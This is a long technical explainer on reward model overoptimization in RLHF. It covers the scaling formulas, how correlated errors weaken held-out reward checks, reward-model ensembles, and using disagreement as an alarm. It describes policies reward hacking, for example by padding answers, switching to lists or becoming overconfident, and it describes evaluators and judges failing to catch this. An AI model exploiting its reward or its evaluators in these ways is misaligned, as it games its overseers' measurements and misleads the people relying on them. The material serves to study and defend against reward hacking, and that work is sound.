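For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25 nats, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles the peak's height and quadruples its KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). According to the formulas, if the policy keeps moving past the peak, it becomes no better than the starting model at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for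 reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. For a better test, they fixed the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then ran n = 60,000 and found that it still held. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the primary model's score, which kept rising roughly in line with √KL.

Their interpretation of the coefficients helps with reading a held-out curve. They attribute the gold score's lower initial slope, compared with the primary score's, to ordinary noise in the primary model. They attribute its later bend, which β sets, mainly to distribution shift. In the worked example above, noise alone would have left the ratio between the two leads roughly constant, so the falling ratio was a sign that noise wasn't the only cause.

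### Size, data and repeated rounds

Larger primary reward models did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes and only β fell as size increased, so a larger reward model gave a later and higher peak.

More preference data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, while four times as much data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on the reserved comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

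Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the reward model any faster. It started out better and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between primary and gold scores. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for predicting how today's much larger policies would behave.

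The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction about retraining the reward model during a project. Suppose a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, and that α and β stay the same. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)), so k rounds gain

d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

The last term, β·d·log k, is the benefit of retraining. It grows with each round, but by less each time, and it can't remove the loss caused by ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues didn't test this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later studied repeated rounds in AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting for RLHF research. Overoptimization tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the simulated truth, but some ways of starting the policy in each round often left it unable to recover from early overoptimization.

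### What a simulated truth leaves out

The gold model in this experiment is equivalent to a perfect held-out reward model, since its score is correct by definition. A real held-out model, like the training reward model, is an imperfect predictor, so its score may start to fall later than human opinion does, or never. Gao and colleagues' curves show how quality can change during training, but not how well a real held-out model would track it.

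*Evaluation Blindness* describes the gold score as human preference, but the falling curves show a reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want, for instance when a rater picks an answer that only appears to complete the task. It also leaves out disagreement between raters, because the gold model always scores a given answer the same way.

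The gold and primary models were also built on the same GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that similarities between reward models may limit how far the results apply to real raters. They add that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The formulas might not hold for policies that can do so.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Other teams have since found the same rise and fall with newer models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and a much smaller primary model, TinyLlama. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm overoptimized, and did so earlier when the primary model was trained on less data and was less accurate. The paper's own training method avoided the decline in this test.

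*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines at high KL for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference comparisons. A team using DPO has no primary reward model's score to plot, but it can still follow a held-out model's score and look for a plateau or a fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest recent experiment of this kind in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, seeking a clearer rule for the effect of preference data. They trained primary models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each primary model could reach.

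Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, so it can't help a policy find anything better than the best of those. A policy's KL divergence K from the starting model limits its gain in a similar way. Together, the two limits give

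gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and it risks overoptimization. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula doesn't give a developer an actual stopping point.

The results closely matched the predicted growth with √(log M). For the smallest primary model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart for that model. On either curve, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern also held when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

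Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the gain from more data therefore comes from more varied data. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and they leave tests with real policy training and human preferences to future work.

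## Why the held-out model must make different mistakes

A second reward model can expose only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the first. Reward models usually share some mistakes, so a developer needs to know how much overlap is acceptable and how to build the second model to reduce that overlap.

### A small model of shared errors

Suppose the held-out model in the earlier best-of-16 example, where half the gain in score was false, shares some of the primary model's errors. Let h be an answer's value to people. The primary reward model scores the answer h + e₁ and the held-out model scores it h + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their errors. h, e₁ and e₂ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent of h but have covariance c with each other, which is also their correlation because each has variance 1. The errors are unrelated when c = 0 and identical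 when c = 1.

Suppose a developer selects answers by their primary score, and the selected answers average z standard deviations above the mean. The primary score has variance 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41, so selection raises it by 1.41z. To find how far any other quantity rises with it, we multiply this gain by the quantity's covariance with the primary score and divide by 2, the primary score's variance. That covariance is 1 for human value and 1 + c for the held-out score. Hence

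gain in primary score = 1.41z

gain in human value = 0.71z

gain in held-out score = 0.71(1 + c)z

For best-of-16, z is about 1.77, which gives these gains:

| c | Primary score | Human value | Held-out score | Share of the false gain that the gap reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0% |

The gap between the two scores is 1.25 × (1 − c), where 1.25 is the false gain, so it shrinks as the errors become more alike. At c = 1 the gap is zero, and the curves look the same as they would if the whole gain were real.

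The errors can also be negatively correlated. At c = −0.5 the held-out score rises by 0.62, half the true gain, so the check exaggerates the drift.

### Errors that make quality fall

In this model, human value always rises with the primary score, so the model can't reproduce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also assumed independent, normally distributed noise. In one of its simulations, the gold score hardly dropped as KL divergence increased, which fits the assumption, but other results didn't match the predictions.

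Quality can fall if the error depends nonlinearly on some feature, as in the earlier example of overlong answers. It can also fall if the errors have heavier tails than a bell curve, so that very large errors are more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

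A rare but large error can have a similar effect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 to the primary score but doesn't change the answer's value to people. With best-of-16, few of the winners contain the phrase, and human value rises by 1.23. With best-of-100, it rises by 1.61. With best-of-1,000, nearly two thirds of the winners contain the phrase, and the gain in human value drops to 0.97.

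If the held-out model ignores the phrase and its other errors are independent, its score rises and falls with human value. But if it also adds 10 for the phrase, its score rises by about 7.3 at best-of-1,000, and the team sees no sign that human value has fallen. Even then, the two models' errors on ordinary answers would have a correlation of only about 0.09, because the phrase is so rare. A low correlation on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that the check will work on heavily optimized ones.

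### What a more different model costs

A developer often has to give up some accuracy to get a held-out model that makes different mistakes. In the small model, a held-out model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time if its error variance is 1, but only 65% of the time if its error variance is 4. The less accurate model's average gain under best-of-16 is still 1.25, as long as its errors are unrelated to the primary model's. But its individual scores are noisier, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many prompts to distinguish the gap from zero with the same confidence.

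A held-out model that is 75% accurate but has c = 0.5 needs about 2.2 times as many prompts as an equally accurate model with unrelated errors, because the gap is half as large. That is slightly fewer prompts than the 65% model needs, but the correlated model is worse for measuring the size of the drift. With enough prompts, the 65% model's average settles at the true gain of 1.25, while the correlated model's average settles at 1.87, an error that more prompts won't remove.

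This reasoning assumes that both models measure the same thing, which isn't always true. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out evaluators from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one evaluator must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, so a gap between either one and a primary model would have been hard to interpret.

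### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google measured how far reward models diverge when their training is almost identical. They pretrained five copies of the company's T5 language model at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of pretraining text they saw. For each task, the team then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

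Two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used reward models trained on human preferences. The preferences for the assistant task came from Anthropic's public comparisons. The third task was summarizing news articles accurately, and its reward models were trained to predict whether a summary followed from its source.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar test data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness. The standard deviation among the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size.

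The reward models disagreed much more about summaries that one of them had selected. For each Reddit post, one reward model chose the best of 64 sampled summaries, and the other models scored its choice. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward model size | Before selection | Model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
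| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

For the largest models, the gap was 0.25 when the other models shared the chooser's pretraining and 0.53 when they didn't. A team that made its held-out model by repeating only the fine-tuning would have seen less than half of the larger gap, and less than a third at the two smaller sizes. Even the larger gap probably understates the false gain, because all 25 models learned from the same preferences.

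Models also chose different winners. Given the same 16 Reddit summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they didn't. (Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.)

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these results to underspecification. The preference data is compatible with many ways of scoring unfamiliar answers, so reward models that do equally well on the usual accuracy test can score those answers differently. As reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was low and the reward models had different pretraining.

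Some of a reward model's errors come from little more than chance, and another model won't repeat them, so a developer has reason to be hopeful about the check. But the held-out model needs different pretraining to provide most of that benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Anthropic's split-data experiment may have understated the drift because its two reward models had the same pretraining data.

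### What combining five models achieved

Combining reward models should make the reward harder to exploit if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. They measured the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

With best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the largest single models produced a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised it to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. On helpfulness, with best-of-32, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

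Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and here the ensembles didn't always prevent a decline. The clearest case was with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where the KL penalty was cut to a tenth of its earlier value. The evaluator's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies trained on a single reward model, but less than half as much, from −0.37 to −0.82, for policies trained on an averaged ensemble of reward models with different pretraining. With the largest reward models, policies trained on either kind of ensemble kept improving as the penalty fell.

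Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their T5 evaluator might share errors with the reward models used in training, since all of them had learned from the same comparisons. So they also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. Its judgments mostly matched the T5 evaluator's on which methods worked best, but its win rates fell as the policy moved further from the starting model, revealing more reward hacking. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate the policy's performance.

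This is the most direct evidence in the paper about held-out checks. The T5 evaluator was larger and more accurate than the reward models it was checking, and was pretrained separately, yet it missed some of the drift that PaLM 2 detected. The comparison doesn't prove that the shared preference data was responsible, because PaLM 2 was also a different kind of model and produced its judgements differently. The experiment also had no human raters, so it can't show which evaluator was closer to human judgement.

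### Mistakes that every model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' answers had moved far from the preference data. They found several, and the ensembles prevented none of them, because in each case every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to the changed answers.

On helpfulness, the policies began to answer with lists. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but after training they made up roughly 50% of the answers for the ensemble and for three of its five members. On Reddit summaries, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied much longer passages from the original post. On news summaries, where the reward was for accuracy, the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

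The lists are the most troubling example because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so a developer who searched the preference data for a bias towards lists would have found none. The preferred summaries were a little longer than the rejected ones, but training exaggerated this difference far beyond anything in the data.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had begun producing answers on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The scores in an ensemble often differ, as they should, on close calls between familiar answers, but they can agree closely on answers unlike any in training. A held-out reward model from the same family would probably have scored these answers highly too. Counting lists and measuring length takes little effort and would have exposed both changes, so a team should plot these statistics alongside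 its reward-model scores.

### Ways to make the models differ

A developer can vary the held-out model's random seed, pretraining, preference data, the people who supply that data, the model family or the type of evaluator. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these much more than others. Much of the recent evidence comes from language-model judges, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare answers, and the pattern of errors they share may differ from that of reward models.

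**Seeds and pretraining.** Eisenstein and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence because they changed one thing at a time. Their five pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the seed, but not how much more a different architecture or text collection would add.

A developer can train the held-out model on a different preference dataset, rather than splitting one dataset as Anthropic did. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model separately on five sets of preferences, covering summaries, web-based question answering, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended conversation. The resulting reward models gave very different scores to the same answers. On the harmlessness data, training on harmlessness shifted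 the scores in the opposite direction from training on any of the other four sets. Training on one set could also lower accuracy on the others.

Some of this disagreement would be useless for a drift check. A reward model trained to compare summaries may score a chatty answer low simply because it would make a bad summary. The second dataset should therefore contain human judgments of the same quality, in the same kind of answer, as the first.

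A new group of raters could remove biases that come from the old group, such as a shared taste for confident answers. The datasets that Zeng and colleagues used came from different people but also covered different tasks, so we can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the tasks. Isolating the effect of the raters would require giving the same answers to two groups, training a reward model on each group's choices, and optimizing a policy against one of the two models. None of the studies described here did this, though it would help show whether the check can catch flattery and similar problems.

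Reward models from different model families can share a bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for particular biases. Four were recent, and the fifth was an older Open Assistant model built on DeBERTa, like the one Meta tested for Llama 2. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer introduced with an admission of doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included such an admission.

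Length affected the reward models differently. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems, had a language model pad them from about 170 words to about 480, and compared each version with a wrong answer. Padding made the older reward model much more likely to prefer the correct answer. It made several of the newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the usual bias towards long answers, less likely to prefer it, and they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

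A team that trained with the older model and checked with a newer one would therefore have a good chance of catching a policy that pads its answers, though it might overestimate the damage. It would probably miss a policy that was becoming overconfident. A single correlation between two models can hide large differences in how much they agree on each flaw, so it makes sense to test a proposed pair on the flaws that worry the team most.

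Surveys of language models suggest that using a model from a different family removes only some of the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement and sharing a base architecture about 8, so most of the agreement remained between unrelated models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar overlap among judges from seven families.

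It is hard for developers to find an accurate held-out model that makes different mistakes, because the best evaluators tend to make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested recent judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the frontier judges, errors were about as correlated for pairs from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

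The correlation on RewardBench hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by a group of smaller open-weight judges, so it probably doesn't arise just because some questions are hard for every judge. They also tested whether training judges with reinforcement learning makes their errors more alike. In three small models, the training made the errors slightly less alike, so the researchers could not identify the cause of the correlation.

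The correlation between frontier judges and the small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Low correlation is desirable in a held-out check, but the small judges were right just 66% of the time. By the formula used for Llama 2 above, a judge with 66% accuracy needs about seven times as many prompts as one with 92% accuracy to detect the same change in win rate. The extra prompts may be worthwhile, since small models take little compute to run. However, the low correlation may not persist through training, because Hossain and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of answers that no policy had optimized against either judge.

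A different type of evaluator may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader, from two vendors. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include reading the rubric too literally, not knowing the raters' unwritten conventions and being reluctant to award top marks, but the paper's data aren't enough to tell these apart.

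A program that checks an answer exactly differs more from a reward model than any of these do. Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing such a program with a learned judge where possible.

The held-out reward model should also differ from the policy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for each model's true accuracy. A judge that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it. If the policy and the held-out reward model started from the same base model, as is common when a developer has only one good base model, they may make the same mistakes.

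### Measuring the overlap

A team would ideally estimate c before relying on a held-out model, but it can't do so from the two models' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any number of evaluators. Any pattern of extra points that the evaluators award, such as 1 point for every confident answer, could reflect a real difference in quality or a shared error. The scores are the same either way, so only outside evidence, such as human ratings, can show which it is.

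Noise in human ratings makes two models' errors look more alike than they are. If a team measures each model's error by subtracting a person's rating from the model's score, any mistake in the rating appears in both errors. If the rating noise has variance τ², the measured covariance is c + τ², where c is the true covariance. For example, if each model's true errors have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.2, rating noise with variance 0.5 raises the measured correlation to 0.7 / 1.5, or about 0.47.

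The remedy that Afrin and Shihab propose is to use two independent measures of quality. In practice, a team could have two people rate every answer. It would subtract the first person's rating from the primary score and the second person's rating from the held-out score:

Cov(h + e₁ − rating₁, h + e₂ − rating₂) = c

The noise drops out of the calculation because the two raters' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. A bias that both raters share won't drop out. If both reward models have also learned that bias from similar raters, the calculation will count it as quality, and the estimate of c will be too low.

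The estimate also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems to try to turn it into a guaranteed limit on how much best-of-n selection could be exploiting the evaluators. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they calculate that a tight enough one would have required about 100,000 pairs. But for a rough estimate of c, a few hundred doubly rated answers should be enough to distinguish a correlation near 0 from one near 0.5. The sample should include answers from best-of-n with a large n, or from late in a training run, since errors that are rare in ordinary answers may be common there.

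## Combining several reward models and using their disagreement

A developer with several reward models can combine their scores into one training reward, so that the policy gains less from exploiting a mistake that only one model makes. The developer can also treat disagreement between the models as a warning, because reward models trained on the same data tend to disagree most about answers unlike that data.

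Any model whose score enters the reward, even as only a fifth of an average, becomes part of the primary reward model, because training then pushes the policy towards whatever that model overrates. A developer who trains five reward models therefore needs to leave at least one out of the reward to use for the held-out check.

### Three rules for combining scores

Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. If k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k, the combined reward is one of these:

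mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁ to r_k

variance-penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement counts against an answer. This table applies the rules to invented scores from three models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
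| A | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.5, 1.0, 1.1 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B, because a single score of 4.5 outweighs two low ones. The minimum picks A, as does the variance penalty with any λ above about 0.08. When C is also available, every rule picks it. If C is a bad answer that all three models overrate, nothing in its scores distinguishes it from a good one.

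The cautious rules can also reject good answers. If B is correct but unusual, the 4.5 may be the only accurate score it received.

The scores need a common scale before a developer combines them, because training doesn't fix a reward model's zero point. If one model scores everything 2 points lower than the others, it will nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble will behave like that model alone. The variance penalty also depends on the scores' units. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

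### What an average leaves behind

The small model of shared errors from the previous section also shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose that each of k reward models has an error variance of 1, and that any two of their errors have covariance c. The error in their average then has variance

c + (1 − c) / k

With c = 0.5 and five models, this is 0.6, and the true gain from best-of-16 rises from 1.25 to 1.40. Even an unlimited number of models would raise the gain only to about 1.45, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that all the models share.

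This affects the choice of held-out model. Suppose the developer keeps a sixth model of the same kind outside the reward, and its error has covariance c with each member's error. The share of the false gain that its score reveals is

(1 − c) / (1 − c + k × c)

With c = 0.5, this gives 50% for a single primary model, as in the earlier table, but only 17% for an ensemble of five. Averaging has already cancelled most of the errors that the sixth model could have exposed, and most of the remaining error is shared. A developer who trains on an ensemble therefore needs an outside model that differs from the members more than they differ from one another.

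### Five reward models against a simulated truth

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment to test the three rules. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They then trained five much smaller reward models on identical data. The five models had the same pretraining and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

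The team ran best-of-n with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With flipped labels, the mean eventually led to overoptimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty didn't. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones.

The 75% improvement looks smaller in a direct comparison. With flipped labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, the answers chosen by ensembles had a win rate of about 58% against those chosen by single models, according to the gold model. Taking the mean (57.8%) did about as well as the more cautious rules, the minimum (58.3%) and the variance penalty (58.2%). Most of the benefit in this setting therefore seems to have come from using five models, regardless of how their scores were combined.

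In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score across the reward models or penalizing the variance in their scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on flipped labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

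Accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't predict which reward models were safe to optimize against. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses did not. A developer therefore can't simply pick the most robust model beforehand, which is a good reason to use an ensemble.

In most cases, ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five. A team with enough compute for five reward models could therefore use four to compute the reward and use the remaining compute for a different kind of model for the held-out check.

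### Why the results look better than those with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate mistakes that all members shared. The design of Coste and colleagues' experiment makes shared mistakes less likely and harder to notice.

The label noise in these experiments was random. A random flip is as likely to favor a long answer as a short one, so across 46,000 pairs the flips create no consistent preference for all five models to learn. Each model may still overfit to particular flipped labels, but how it does so depends partly on its seed, so combining the models reduces the damage. Human mistakes, however, often favor one kind of answer, such as confident ones, and all five models would learn that preference.

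The labelled answers also came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the reward models were trained on many answers like the first ones they had to score. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their helpfulness models on answers that Anthropic's models wrote.

This setup also treats the gold model's biases as truth, and the paper's sample answers show what a high gold score can miss. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with the variance penalty named Seattle-Tacoma but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The policy trained on a single reward model gave a much more accurate distance of 10 miles but then repeated itself at length. Coste and colleagues describe the cautious ensembles' answers as strong. A policy this small will often make up facts, so one answer proves little, but the ensemble clearly fixed the repetition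 without correcting the geography.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained reward models on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then used them to train policies from four base models. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on InfoRM, their own reward model. The table shows InfoRM's percentage win rate on helpfulness prompts, counting a tie as half a win. A lower figure means the other policy did better.

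| Reward for the other policy | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 72 | 83 | 79 | 60 |
| Ensemble, mean | 67 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 63 | 70 | 64 | 57 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 67 | 65 | 63 | 59 |

Ensembles did better than a single reward model in every column, so they helped with human preferences too. But the cautious rules had no consistent advantage, since the minimum did best with the two Llama models and the mean did best with Mistral and Qwen. The evidence is indirect because these figures compare each ensemble with InfoRM, not with the other ensembles. The figures also depend on GPT-4's judgement.

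### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up about 70 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and every answer has to pass through all five. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the memory and computation needed, most of which also make the models more alike.

The reward models in an ensemble can share one network, the backbone, which turns an answer into a list of features. Each reward model then adds only its own head, a final layer that computes a score as a weighted sum of the features. If the backbone produces 4,096 features, each additional reward model adds only about 4,096 weights.

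In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and took the minimum of their scores. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score. The heads did about as well as three separate reward models, with less memory and training time. The team chose three members, saying that earlier work found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable improvement from three to four.

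Heads on one backbone can't disagree about anything the backbone fails to represent. If it gives a padded answer and a thorough one nearly the same features, every head will give them nearly the same score. Training also makes the heads more alike. With a frozen backbone, heads trained on the same comparisons approach the same solution and keep their initial differences mainly in features that hardly vary in the data. Those differences could still be useful, since an unfamiliar answer may differ from the training data in those features.

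The results support a shared backbone for the training reward more than for an alarm. An alarm needs the ensemble's uncertainty estimates to be strongly related to the model's actual errors, but a training reward can benefit from a little extra caution even if they aren't. Ahmed and colleagues report that earlier work on summarization by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found only a weak relationship for such an ensemble, and suggest that the type of task may explain why their own results differ.

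A developer can also freeze one large network and train a small low-rank adapter for each ensemble member. Instead of updating a full 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, each member learns two thin matrices whose product is added to the frozen matrix. If the thin matrices are 8 wide, they contain about 0.4% as many numbers as the full one. Adapters can change how a member represents an answer, so they allow more variety than separate heads. But all the members share the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that much of the useful disagreement came from different pretraining.

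Another approach, WARM, trains several reward models and averages their weights into a single model. Scoring an answer then takes no more compute than with one ordinary reward model. However, the developer can no longer choose how to combine the scores, because a single model gives only one score, with no minimum or variance to calculate. Averaging also generally requires the models to start from the same pretrained network, since networks pretrained separately tend to store similar information in different places.

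Miao and colleagues included weight averaging in their comparison. On the same helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's win rate against it was 74% with Llama 2, 72% with Mistral and Qwen, and 64% with Llama 3. Weight averaging did worse than all three ensembles with every model. With the two Llama models, it seemed no better than a single reward model, although it looked better on harmlessness.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one model. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts" and train the model so that each piece of text passes through one shared expert and a few of the others. They then average the experts back into an ordinary network. In a test with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions that used four or six of the other experts generally had higher gold scores than seed ensembles or WARM, though their scores still fell after peaking. With six experts,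 the unmerged version's gold score generally kept rising, so merging may have removed some of the protection.

However, Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same human preferences as the reward models it was used to check, so a bias in those preferences would raise the gold score too. They acknowledge that ensembles and WARM can fail when the members share biases, but this test can't show whether their own method avoids the problem.

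Two reward models can also choose each other's training data, as in *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025). In every batch, each model passed the other the comparisons on which its own loss was lowest, to filter out mislabelled pairs. On RewardBench, a single ordinary model scored 66.5%, an ensemble of two scored 68.8%, and the two cooperating models scored 76.4% and 77.6% individually. Either would be a reasonable primary reward model, but they would make a poor pair of primary and held-out models because each influenced what the other learned.

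### Disagreement as an alarm

A team can use disagreement as a warning sign, without human ratings, by scoring each checkpoint's answers with every reward model in the ensemble and tracking the average variance. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean of five reward models' scores, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5 times with flipped ones. The variance started much higher with flipped labels, so a team should compare the variance at later checkpoints with that of its own starting policy, not with a threshold from another project.

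The variance rose much less when the reward included a penalty for it, by only about 20% with flipped labels and λ = 0.1. The penalty is meant to do this, but it also makes the variance harder to interpret as a warning sign, because the policy now earns more for answers on which the models agree, including answers like C. Low variance could mean that the policy has stopped exploiting individual models, or that it has found a mistake they all make. Coste and colleagues could use the gold score to tell which had happened, but a developer without one needs an outside reward model or human ratings.

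Keeping the variance out of the reward preserves the alarm, but it still misses shared errors. In the small model above, the expected variance among k scores for the same answer is

(1 − c) × (1 − 1/k)

This falls to zero as c approaches 1, however large the errors are. In the example with three answers, A and C have the same variance, although one is good and the other is bad.

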